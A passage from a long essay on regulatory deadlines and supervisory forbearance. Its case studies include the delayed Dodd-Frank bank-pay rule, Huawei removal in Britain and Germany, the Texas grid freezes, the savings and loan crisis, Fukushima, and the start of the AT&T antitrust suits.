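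Six agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the SEC, have to write the incentive-pay rule jointly. Their first proposal, recorded in the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2011), came out only weeks before the final rule was due. In 2016 they proposed a different version, which would have made top executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60 percent of their incentive pay. In May 2024 four of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, according to Mayer Brown's *Some US Regulators Repropose Joint Rule on Incentive-Based Compensation* (2024), but the Fed and the SEC didn't join them. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that he first wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve. The SEC was waiting for the Fed. In 2025 the SEC moved the rule from its short-term agenda to its long-term one, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

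Congress set an April 2011 deadline but didn't say what should happen if the agencies missed it, and they faced no consequences when they did. Section 956 doesn't restrict pay at banks until the six agencies issue a joint rule. Any of them can block the rule by doing nothing, and none has to take the blame alone.

A court can sometimes order an agency to finish an overdue rule, but Congress can still cancel the rule afterwards. The charity Oxfam sued the SEC for delaying another rule required by Dodd-Frank, on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. A judge ruled in 2015 that the delay was unlawful, and the SEC finished the rule the next year. Congress cancelled it in 2017.

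Thomson Reuters' *SEC Waiting for the Fed Banker Incentive Compensation Rulemaking* attributes the long delay to strong opposition from banks. Fading attention probably helped them. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) counted more than 10,000 comments on the 2011 proposal but just over 100 on the 2016 one. Comment counts are a rough measure of attention, since one campaign can produce thousands of similar letters. Structural power seems less important here, because a bank can defer a bonus without lending less.

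Powell's question was reasonable. Bank regulators had issued guidance on incentive pay in 2010, and banks may have changed their practices enough to make a new rule unnecessary. But Congress had already required a rule. Regulators who disagreed could have published their evidence and asked Congress to repeal the requirement.

### Britain's dates for removing Huawei

Telephone companies had more concrete reasons for needing time when governments told them to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. Officials feared that the Chinese state could make Huawei help it spy on or disrupt networks. A mobile network has a *core*, which directs traffic and holds sensitive data, and an *access network* of masts and antennas that connects phones to the core. Replacing the access network means visiting thousands of sites.

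In January 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks and limit it to 35 percent of the 5G access network within three years. American sanctions then cut Huawei off from US chip technology, and the British government considered a complete ban. In early July, Howard Watson, BT's technology chief, told a parliamentary committee that removing everything in three years would mean "blackouts throughout the country". BT wanted at least five years and ideally seven. Vodafone also said it needed at least five, and estimated that tighter restrictions would cost in the low billions of pounds.

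Days later the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they had (UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). That month, executives from both companies told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) inquiry that their companies had recommended 2027.

These dates were only guidance until October 2022, when the government sent legal notices to 35 operators. Some of the dates changed along the way:

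| Requirement | Earlier date | Date in the legal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei from the core | January 28, 2023 | December 31, 2023 |
| Limit it to 35% of the 5G access network | January 28, 2023 | July 31, 2023 |
| Limit it to 35% of the full-fibre access network | July 31, 2023 | October 31, 2023 |
| Remove it from sites important to national security | January 28, 2023 | Unchanged |
| Remove it from 5G networks entirely | End of 2027 | Unchanged |

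The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) explains why the government gave operators eleven more months to meet the core deadline. Some operators said that the pandemic and supply shortages had put them behind, and that rushing would seriously disrupt service for millions of customers. The government acknowledged that the extension would prolong the security risk. In return, operators had to report in January and July 2023 on what they had done and what remained.

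The government refused other requests. One operator wanted to measure the 35 percent fibre limit against the network it had committed to build, including lines that didn't exist yet. Officials replied that Huawei's share of the working network could then stay above 35 percent indefinitely. Despite complaints about the cost, they also kept a 2025 deadline for removing high-capacity transmission equipment, but narrowed it to equipment in the core. This change clarified the requirement but also weakened it slightly.

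BT met the 35 percent limit on time, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024), but missed the extended deadline for the core. By then it had removed 99 percent of the core equipment. The remaining equipment managed customers' data allowances and carried no traffic, Watson said in Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*. BT had planned to clear Huawei from its mobile core by 2020, before there was any legal deadline. It told Parliament that it had put this off to avoid replacing the core once for 4G and again for 5G.

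The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. The minister decides whether to impose one, using reports from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In March 2024 Ofcom delivered its report on the core deadline, but it refused to release even a summary because the law protects information about individual businesses (Ofcom's *Removal of Huawei from Core Network Functions by 31 December* (2024)). In *5G compliance* (2026), Ofcom said it held no list of breaches and that the ministry would have that information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the minister excused BT for a good reason, or how well other operators complied.

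### Were the warnings of blackouts justified?

The operators were probably right that three years was too short. Two thirds of BT's 4G access network came from Huawei, and its 5G equipment depended on the 4G equipment underneath. Where the coverage of masts overlaps, an engineer can switch one off and customers will still have a weaker service. To replace everything quickly, BT would have had to switch off neighbouring masts together and close streets in London so that cranes could lift equipment onto roofs.

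Vodafone executives gave different estimates of the disruption. One told MPs in early July that customers near a mast might lose their signal for a couple of days. Later that month another said that a full replacement would put a site out of action for two to three weeks. They may have been describing different kinds of work, but a minister choosing a date would need to know which figure was typical.

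The case for 2027 was also partly financial. Mobile equipment lasts seven or eight years, so a seven-year deadline would let BT replace much of it on its normal schedule. Watson said the longer timetable would keep the cost of the whole removal within the £500 million BT had already set aside for the 35 percent limit. By the operators' own estimates, they needed at least five years to avoid blackouts. The remaining time mainly made the work cheaper and easier, but it kept equipment the government considered unsafe in use for longer. That may have been a sensible trade, but it is a separate justification from avoiding blackouts.

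Progress since then suggests that the operators didn't greatly exaggerate the difficulty, though the 2027 deadline still stands. Tarre (2026) reports in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that replacement has taken longer than expected and that one connectivity specialist blames it for London's poor 5G performance.

### Germany's later and looser deadline

In 2023 the German interior ministry planned to make operators remove critical Chinese components from their 5G cores by 2026 and reduce the Chinese share of other equipment. Operators warned of disruption and legal action, according to Reuters' *Germany weighs curbs on Huawei*. In July 2024 the government settled for contracts that require Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to remove components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. The operators have until the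 end of 2029 to replace the critical functions of the software that manages the rest of the 5G network.

Operators had little to do to meet the first deadline. Neither Chinese company was a key supplier of their cores, as TelecomTV's *Germany finally unveils Huawei, ZTE ban plan* points out, and Deutsche Telekom had decided to remove Huawei from its core in 2019. The access network was more difficult, as Chinese companies had supplied 59 percent of its 5G equipment by the end of 2022. The contracts cover only the management software there, so the antennas can stay. The full terms are secret, but journalists infer that operators may even keep installing Huawei antennas, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Deutsche Telekom mówi „nie” Brukseli. Chodzi o chińskie anteny i miliardy euro*. Britain banned new installations in 2022, so the amount of equipment left to remove can't grow, even if the final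 deadline changes.

Germany's concession therefore weakened the rules as well as delaying them. The government may have had a good reason, since replacing more than half of a country's 5G masts is a huge job. But it told parliament in March 2026 that it had no findings on what the replacement would cost operators, and that the results of network security audits were business secrets (heise's *5G Security Network*). Without that information, it's hard to judge whether the delay to 2029 was necessary.

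The contracts have also made it harder to tighten the rules. In November 2026, *5G* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten report, said the interior ministry was preparing stricter limits on Chinese equipment. According to Rzeczpospolita, operators objected and cited the 2024 agreement, which doesn't treat antennas as critical. Tim Höttges, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, cited the same agreement that month when he rejected a separate EU proposal to remove such equipment, saying he saw no change to what the company had settled with the German government. An operator that has planned its spending around a signed contract can fairly complain if the government changes the terms, which is a good reason to settle the scope before signing.

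### When the government doesn't pay its share

The United States offered to pay small operators to remove Chinese equipment. In December 2020 Congress voted $1.9 billion for this, but the Federal Communications Commission later approved costs of nearly $5 billion, so it could reimburse only about 40 percent of what each company needed. Companies had a year to finish after receiving their first payment, and many asked for extensions because they couldn't afford the work. Congress didn't authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024.

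Rural operators had little economic importance. They lacked money that Congress had led them to expect, and most of them weren't resisting the rule. A government that makes compliance depend on a subsidy has to count the deadline from the date the money is available, or it will grant extensions to almost everyone.

### Texas power plants and the cold

Texas authorities at first set no deadline for power plants to prepare for cold weather. In February 2011, a cold spell froze pipes and instruments at plants across the state, and rolling blackouts affected 3.2 million customers. Federal energy regulators and the body that writes reliability standards for the grid investigated and found that many of the plants that failed had also failed in a 1989 freeze, after which the state had recommended improvements but not required them. The investigators recommended insulation, heaters for exposed pipes,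 windbreaks and better maintenance.

Texas responded with a law that had the state's utility commission review power companies' emergency plans and report on how ready they were. The standards body published a guideline, which was also voluntary. Companies had to have a plan, but nobody set a temperature their plants had to withstand, a deadline for installing the equipment or a fine for leaving it out. Winter preparation cost money every year but helped only in a rare freeze, when much of the benefit went to other people. The ten years that followed were mostly mild, which made the preparation easy to postpone.

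In February 2021 a longer and colder storm arrived. The operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to prevent a complete collapse of the grid, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths linked to the storm, most of them from the cold.

The federal inquiry that followed found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states had stopped, run below capacity or failed to start. Freezing caused 44 percent of the failures, and fuel problems, mainly failures in the natural gas supply, caused another 31 percent. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum that the owner said the unit could handle. Stricter design standards alone would not have prevented those failures, because somebody also had to check that plants could do what their owners claimed. Despite a decade of reminders,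 26 units on the Texas grid had no winter plan.

The state then acted quickly. A 2021 law made winter preparation compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day. That October the utility commission gave plants until December 1 to adopt measures that a consultant had recommended in 2012 and to repair whatever had failed in February. Inspectors visited 324 power plants and transmission sites that winter, and all but three passed. Most of the basic work had evidently been possible for years. In 2022 the state added a tougher standard based on local weather records and a separate rule for important gas facilities. Compulsory federal standards for power plants began in 2023.

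Texas got through a severe freeze in December 2022 without ordering blackouts, while utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut power to customers. The freeze was much shorter than the one in 2021, so it only partly tested the new rules.

### Telling a necessary transition from an open-ended one

The Texas plants met a six-week deadline because the work was simple and well understood. British operators needed years because they had to rebuild masts that people were using. The length of a transition is therefore poor evidence of whether it is necessary, and what a firm has to do in the meantime is a better guide.

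Interim milestones are useful only if they cover the difficult part of the work. Meeting Germany's 2026 deadline for the core doesn't show whether operators will be ready in 2029, because the 2029 work is in a different part of the network. Britain's 35 percent limit was a better milestone because operators had to start replacing masts to meet it. The progress reports that came with the core extension also gave officials a chance to spot problems before the new deadline.

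Published cost estimates let outsiders check whether firms need the time they ask for. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a 36-month deadline for removing risky suppliers' equipment across the EU. It expected this to cost €10 billion to €13 billion, according to *Replacing Chinese equipment suppliers costs EU up to 40 billion euros* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A study commissioned by seven operators put the direct cost at around €35 billion (Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors*). By September, EU governments were asking for a more flexible deadline. Anyone comparing such estimates should check how much of the equipment the operators would have replaced soon anyway. BT's experience suggests that this can change the estimated cost a great deal, and that the cost also depends on the deadline.

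A rule also needs a default that takes effect automatically if the deadline passes. Congress has occasionally written one into law for agencies. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline of May 1990, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills. This gave companies a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last of them on time. Section 956 gave banks the opposite incentive. If Congress had limited bonuses itself until the agencies agreed on a rule, banks would probably have pressed the agencies to hurry. The temporary limit would have had to be tolerable, though, because Congress is likely to repeal a seriously damaging default before it takes effect.

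Shutdown can't be the default penalty when a firm that provides an essential service misses a deadline. Regulators can more easily ban the firm from installing more of the unsafe equipment, or charge it a daily fine that rises with the work left undone. Legislators can still postpone the deadline, as the EU has done with some of its AI obligations. When they do, they should at least require each firm that wants more time to show what it has finished, explain what is holding up the rest, and publish as much of that as security allows.

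## Supervising firms that cannot easily be closed or stopped

Supervisors can close a small firm that keeps breaking the rules, and its customers will go elsewhere. They can't so easily close a large bank or stop a nuclear plant, so they have often chosen forbearance.

When a supervisor closes an insolvent bank, the bank's condition becomes public, and depositors may doubt other banks that the same supervisor has called sound. The deposit insurance fund has to pay at once for a loss that might have shrunk with time. Firms that lent to the bank may also fail. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) describe supervisors as weighing the immediate damage to their reputation, to politicians and to public finances against the risk of a wider crisis later. Earlier research they review adds less respectable motives for delay, such as a wish to hide weak supervision or bad past decisions.

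### The insolvency of American savings and loan associations

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at fixed interest rates. In 1980 a federal fund insured about 4,000 of them, with $604 billion in assets. When interest rates then rose to record levels, S&Ls had to pay savers more, but their old mortgages earned no more than before. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls with about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent.

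The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised savings and loans (S&Ls) and also ran their insurance fund, which had $6.3 billion. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The Board therefore couldn't have closed them all. The Reagan administration opposed spending any cash on the problem and didn't want to alarm the public with a wave of closures. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates fell.

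So the Board made it easier for S&Ls to count as sound. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. New S&Ls had 20 years to reach even that level, so investors with $2 million could build up $1.3 billion in assets within a year. The Board also let S&Ls spread certain losses over ten years and count increases in the appraised value of their own offices as capital.

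Its most far-reaching accounting change concerned goodwill. The FDIC gives the example of a healthy S&L that takes over an insolvent one. The insolvent S&L owes depositors $100,000 and owns a $100,000 mortgage that is now worth only $80,000, because it pays 8 percent when new mortgages pay much more. The buyer records the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and writes it off gradually as a cost. It also records the $20,000 discount on the mortgage gradually as income, because it expects the borrower to repay in full. Until 1982 both took about ten years and cancelled out. Then the Board let S&Ls write off goodwill over as many as 40 years:

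- Yearly income from the discount: $20,000 ÷ 10 = $2,000
- Yearly cost of the goodwill: $20,000 ÷ 40 = $500
- Reported profit: $1,500 a year for ten years, followed by 30 years of $500 costs

A savings and loan could report higher profits for a decade by absorbing an insolvent competitor. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the capital the industry reported to its regulator.

The accounting relief also weakened the Board's own powers, because the Board could take enforcement action only once an S&L's reported capital showed it to be insolvent under the lenient rules. The Board also had few people to take such action. In 1984 it paid its examiners $24,775 on average, while the FDIC paid $32,505, and S&Ls regularly hired away the Board's experienced examiners. The officials who were supposed to act on examiners' findings worked for regional banks that the S&Ls owned.

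### Why an insolvent lender gains from a bad gamble

Leaving an insolvent lender open is dangerous because its owners have nothing left to lose. Imagine an S&L that owes insured depositors 100 and owns assets worth 90. Its managers find a property deal with a 20 percent chance of gaining 40 and an 80 percent chance of losing 30. On average the deal loses a lot of money:

average result = (0.2 × 40) − (0.8 × 30) = −16

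No sensible investor would accept those odds with their own money, but the S&L's owners would:

| | Assets afterwards | Owners' share | Insurance fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now, or invest safely | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds (20%) | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Gamble fails (80%) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Gamble, on average | 74 | 6 | 32 |

The gamble is worth 6 to the owners and costs the insurance fund an extra 22. Depositors have no reason to object, because the fund protects them either way.

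If the same S&L had assets of 115, its owners would already have 15. The gamble would give them 55 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 11, so they would turn it down. Owners gain from this gamble if their capital is below 10, even if the S&L is still solvent. Cutting capital requirements to 3 percent was therefore risky for healthy S&Ls too.

Congress made such gambles much easier. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let S&Ls lend property developers the full appraised value of a project, and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. An S&L could also make a bad development loan look profitable. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The S&L would lend $1.28 million and keep $280,000 of it to cover the interest and fee, so it could report income before the developer had paid anything.

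Interest rates fell sharply in 1983, as the optimists had predicted, and many traditional S&Ls became profitable again. But the number of insolvent S&Ls rose to 515 that year, and they were free to keep growing. From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Empire Savings in Texas grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years before it failed in 1984. Insolvent S&Ls attracted deposits by offering high interest rates, which sound competitors then had to match. In Texas, this raised the rates that healthy banks and S&Ls paid on deposits by at least half a percentage point.

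The Board began to restrict growth in late 1984, against bitter opposition from the industry, the administration and key members of Congress. The industry also fought attempts to refill the insurance fund in 1986 and 1987. By then property prices were falling in the Southwest, and many development loans had gone bad. The government did not start cleaning up the industry in earnest until 1989. The final cost was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring regulators to act early when a bank's capital falls.

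Forbearance does not explain the whole difference between $25 billion and $160 billion. The lower figure rests on a rough assumption that the insolvent S&Ls owed 10 percent more than they owned, and the higher one includes S&Ls that were solvent in 1983 and failed later. Comparing S&Ls with mutual savings banks is a better test, because the savings banks had the same problem with interest rates but a different insurer, the FDIC. The FDIC had enough money to close failing savings banks. It allowed others to operate with too little capital but restricted their growth, and the losses were far smaller. This favorable account is the FDIC's own, but the national commission also credited the growth limits and more sparing use of accounting tricks.

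### Leniency over Latin American loans

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't make the payments due on its $80 billion foreign debt. By October 1983, 27 countries had rescheduled their debts to banks or were trying to. According to the FDIC's *The LDC Debt Crisis* ("LDC" stands for less developed country), loans to these countries came to 217 percent of capital and loss reserves at the average large American bank at the end of 1982. If half the loans had become worthless, the losses would have wiped out the bank's capital and reserves.

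Regulators had helped the banks get into this position. By law, a national bank could lend no more than 10 percent of its capital to any one borrower. In 1979 the Comptroller of the Currency decided that a foreign government's agencies and companies could count as separate borrowers if each had the means to service its own debt and was borrowing for its own business. The Comptroller left the banks to judge whether a borrower qualified. A Senate committee pointed out that a bank could now comply with the law even if its loans to 20 public bodies in Brazil added up to far more than the limit. If the Comptroller had treated a government's agencies and companies as one borrower, almost all the largest banks would have been breaking the law when the crisis came.

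After 1982 American regulators, unlike some in Europe, didn't make banks set aside large reserves against these loans. William Seidman, who later chaired the FDIC, thought requiring such reserves might have made seven or eight of the ten largest American banks insolvent and caused a panic. He believed the regulators had made the right choice.

The banks used the time to reschedule the loans and build up capital, and they did little new lending abroad. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set minimum capital levels for all banks. In May 1987 Citicorp set aside $3.3 billion, more than 30 percent of what developing countries owed it, and the other large banks soon did the same. The eight largest together lost $5.5 billion that year, but by then they could absorb the losses, and no large American bank failed because of these loans.

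Seidman explained the different outcomes by saying that the banks had time to make new arrangements with their debtors and raise capital, while nobody had a visible plan for the S&Ls to recover. The FDIC's figures on both industries support him:

| End of 1982 to end of 1985 | S&Ls | Eight largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total assets | 56% | 9% |
| Capital as a share of assets | 0.5% to 0.8% | 4.0% to 4.8% |
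| Risky loans as a share of assets | 7.4% to 12.1% (commercial property and land) | 10.0% to 9.5% (developing countries) |

The banks' capital figures overstated their strength, because the banks hadn't yet recognised most of their losses. But the banks were slowly reducing their main risk, while the S&Ls were adding to theirs.

The policy's success depends partly on whose losses count. LibreTexts' *Finance 1982 Debt Crisis* notes that many debtor countries cut spending on health, education, infrastructure and public jobs, and that lenders eventually forgave about a third of the debt. Banks that were too weak financially to admit a loss had good reason to put off debt relief, and the US government didn't back it until 1989. But leniency towards American banks didn't cause the debt crisis, and a banking panic might have hurt the debtors even more.

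Critics also worried that banks would expect the same leniency next time. The Cato Institute quotes an officer of a large New York bank as saying that banks that lend too much "know there will be a bailout". One anonymous banker's remark is weak evidence about the industry, but the S&Ls' owners had the same incentive.

### Are governments slower to act when many banks are weak?

These two cases can't show what governments usually do, but there are reasons to expect governments to wait when many banks are in trouble. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out in *Too many to fail* that when only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them. When many fail together, the survivors don't have enough money to buy them all, and some would have to be sold to outside investors who get less value out of them. A rescue is then cheaper, and banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as each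 other. But a weak banking system could also make regulators act faster, to stop the trouble from spreading.

*Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging economies from the start of 1994 to the end of 2000. No government-owned bank failed, so the study concentrated on 164 private ones. Governments took over or closed 40 of these, and kept 34 of those 40 running. Other banks bought another 32. The banks that governments took over or closed had been losing an average of 1.9 percent of their assets a year, which suggests that officials had often waited for years before acting.

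The two economists estimated each bank's *hazard*, meaning the rate at which governments step in at a given moment among banks that have survived until then. In simplified form:

hazard = baseline × *e*^(*a* × the bank's own health + *b* × other banks' health + other factors)

Brown and Dinç measured health mainly by capital as a share of assets. *b* would be zero if officials considered only the bank they were deciding on, and positive if they held back when the other banks were weak. Brown and Dinç estimated a separate hazard for being bought by another bank, because a bank that has been sold can no longer fail and weak banks may be more eager to sell.

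The estimate of *b* was positive. When the health of a country's other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the hazard of government intervention in a bank rose by about 15 to 40 percent. A bank with a 10 percent chance of being taken over or closed within a year in a weak system would have a chance of roughly 11 to 14 percent in a strong one. The result held after accounting for economic growth, inflation, banking crises, International Monetary Fund loans and bank size.

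The effect was stronger for larger banks and for countries with larger budget deficits. The link with deficits suggests governments delay partly because they can't afford to act, as happened with the S&Ls. Brown and Dinç found no sign that governments were waiting because other banks had lent money to the failing one, but this test was weak because they had only yearly figures for loans that often last a single night. They also counted only takeovers and closures, so a government that lent a bank money or bought its bad loans appears in the data as having done nothing.

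Not all of the delays were prudent. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005), an earlier study of the same banks, found that governments were much less likely to take over or close a failing bank before an election than after one, even though an approaching election doesn't make a bank easier to save.

### Fukushima and the reactors that "will not be stopped"

A nuclear regulator who finds a dangerous weakness in a working plant has a similar problem. Ordering the plant to stop reduces the electricity supply and reveals to the public that the plant wasn't safe before.

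On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down because operators couldn't cool them, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

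TEPCO's own engineers had identified the danger. In 2002 a government research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where TEPCO had assumed that none would happen. In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered rare tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the 2002 warning, and in spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood only 10 metres above sea level.

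*TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in an investigation published ten years after the accident, uses court records to trace what happened next. The engineers began studying a seawall and a breakwater. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the question and kept the old, lower estimate in the meantime. The engineers' group manager saw this as "buying time". Another senior manager later told prosecutors that they had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

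The postponement then became a reason for further delay. In 2009 the engineers wanted a team from several departments to work on tsunami protection. TEPCO did not know what water level to design for because it had sent that question away for study, and a manager in another department replied that the company could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for an unknown level.

NISA had asked TEPCO to finish the earthquake checks by 2009, but TEPCO privately decided to finish them in 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of the required strengthening on the three oldest reactors. The parliamentary commission concluded that NISA had tacitly agreed to the delay. It also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions despite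 knowing it had prepared nothing for this.

NISA treated a long power loss in much the same way. It told power companies that they didn't need to plan for one, because a long loss was unlikely and they had other safeguards. It then asked the companies to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this from NISA. When the power did fail, workers had no procedure or training for losing both the mains supply and the batteries. They took batteries out of their own cars and drove to hardware shops to buy more.

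The commission, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, concluded that regulators and operators had put their organisations' interests first and decided that reactors "will not be stopped". The commission thought TEPCO resisted new rules because they could interrupt its operations and help people suing it. Regulators had committed themselves to the claim that the plants were safe, and a strict new rule would have cast doubt on that claim. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan ended this arrangement after the accident by creating a separate regulator.

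### TEPCO's political and economic influence

TEPCO's economic weight and its lobbying were closely connected. Japanese power companies had regional monopolies and could pass nearly all their costs on to electricity users, so they had huge budgets and little reason to bargain over the prices they paid. That made them valuable customers for much of Japanese industry. They also hired retired officials and ran large political departments. From 1971 to 2008, every TEPCO president came from either the department that dealt with politicians or the one that dealt with officials.

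The companies had officially stopped making political donations in 1974, but Okuyama reports that money still reached politicians through individual executives, tickets for fundraising parties and payments for research. A former vice president of Kansai Electric, another power company, said that his firm spent about 500 million yen a year on politicians in his time. He said the company could not risk antagonizing the government, which controlled the permits for building and inspecting plants. The government and the companies therefore depended on each other, because the government needed electricity and controlled the companies' prices and permits.

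TEPCO also influenced a new government earthquake assessment. On March 3, 2011, its staff met the officials drafting it and asked them to change a sentence that could suggest huge earthquakes had repeatedly struck the region. Five days later, the draft included a statement that there wasn't enough data to be sure. The scientific point may have been fair, but Okuyama objects that a company with a stake in the outcome made it in private.

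The political scientist Ryunoshin Kamikawa, whom Okuyama cites, argues that TEPCO could ignore repeated warnings because it was powerful enough to suppress its regulators. That helps to explain why NISA was so passive, but not why TEPCO's managers rejected their own engineers' advice, since no regulator was pressing them to reject it. Okuyama attributes their decision mainly to poor communication between specialists and a culture in which staff rarely challenged their superiors.

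Japanese law also promised nuclear operators state help with compensation after an accident. By July 2020 TEPCO had paid victims about 9.5 trillion yen and received about 9.4 trillion from a state-backed body. TEPCO is supposed to repay that money over time. Okuyama thinks this promise of help weakened the companies' incentive to spend on safety, much as deposit insurance did for the S&Ls. The comparison is limited, because TEPCO was solvent before the accident and its shareholders had a great deal to lose. The state took control of the company afterwards.

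NISA had options short of stopping the reactors. TEPCO could have stored spare batteries, or moved some of the electrical equipment out of the basements, while engineers argued about the height of a seawall. One air-cooled generator, at reactor 6, kept working through the flood. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on, and TEPCO had adopted, measures that American regulators ordered after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

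### What the courts decided about Fukushima

Japanese courts have reached different conclusions about who was responsible:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | The state did not have to compensate evacuees |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Four former executives had to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen in a case brought by shareholders |
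| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive; the third had died |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Overturned the order to pay 13 trillion yen |

Much of the disagreement was about the 2002 warning. The judges in the criminal case didn't think it was reliable enough to oblige the executives to stop the plant. The judges who ordered the huge payment found it reliable and thought that waterproofing the buildings would probably have prevented the disaster, but the High Court disagreed. After its ruling, neither the state nor any former executive was under a court order to pay for the accident, although TEPCO owed victims compensation regardless of fault.

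The Supreme Court's 2022 decision raises the strongest doubt about the commission's view that regulators could have prevented the accident. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered protection based on the 15.7-metre estimate, the tsunami would probably have flooded the plant because it was so much larger in extent than the estimated one. This is a serious argument about a seawall but a much weaker one about backup power, since batteries stored on high ground would have been useful whatever the size of the wave.

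These rulings also don't settle whether NISA supervised TEPCO well. To send someone to prison, a criminal court needs strong proof that they could have foreseen a disaster, but a regulator can reasonably order a cheap precaution against a danger that is only possible.

### When forbearance works

Forbearance is most likely to work when time can solve part of the problem. Interest rates can fall, and a bank can earn enough to cover an old loss. A tsunami doesn't become less likely while a company studies it, so every year of delay at Fukushima added another year of risk. The only good reason to wait there was to design better protection, and TEPCO had put that work on hold.

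Forbearance also works only if the firm cannot take on more risk in the meantime. The optimists were right about interest rates in 1983, but forbearance still failed because insolvent S&Ls could take in more insured deposits and put them into risky property investments. Limits on growth are probably the most useful condition a supervisor can set when giving a firm more time.

Supervisors need good information and the means to act if the firm doesn't recover. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* accepts that closing weak banks too hastily can bring down a banking system, and that occasional leniency can work when regulators are sophisticated. It recommends less discretion in developing countries, partly because supervisors there have worse information and are more likely to have interests that conflict with the public's. By that reasoning, the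 Bank Board shouldn't have had much discretion either, even though it worked in one of the world's richest countries, because its examiners were underpaid, its regional supervisors answered to the industry, and its insurance fund could cover only a quarter of the losses.

A supervisor who gives a firm more time can still keep an accurate record of the breach. The Bank Board could have let S&Ls operate below the 5 percent minimum while still measuring their capital properly. It would then have known which ones were getting worse, and kept the legal grounds to stop them from growing.

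## Enforcing the law against a firm that provides an essential service

When supervision fails, a government can take a firm to court. But if customers can't get the service anywhere else, a severe penalty may hurt them too, and the firm's lawyers will argue this in its defense. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) relied on this argument in two antitrust cases. The company remained intact after the first case ended in 1956, but it gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 as a result of the second.

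AT&T's businesses, together called the Bell System, dominated American telephony. Western Electric made the equipment, Bell Laboratories did the research, and a division called Long Lines carried long-distance calls. More than twenty local companies connected homes and offices to the network.

### The suit of 1949

The Justice Department sued in January 1949, accusing AT&T of monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, end their exclusive dealings and license its patents to other manufacturers. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* points out that the case was weakened by a recent finding from California's utility commission that Western Electric's prices were 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers. But that comparison couldn't show what Western Electric would have charged if it had needed to compete for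 AT&T's orders.

AT&T also did important military work, including building missiles and managing Sandia National Laboratories. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the war ended. AT&T's lawyers argued that preparing for trial was taking key executives away from defence projects. Lovett asked for a postponement in March, but the attorney general refused.

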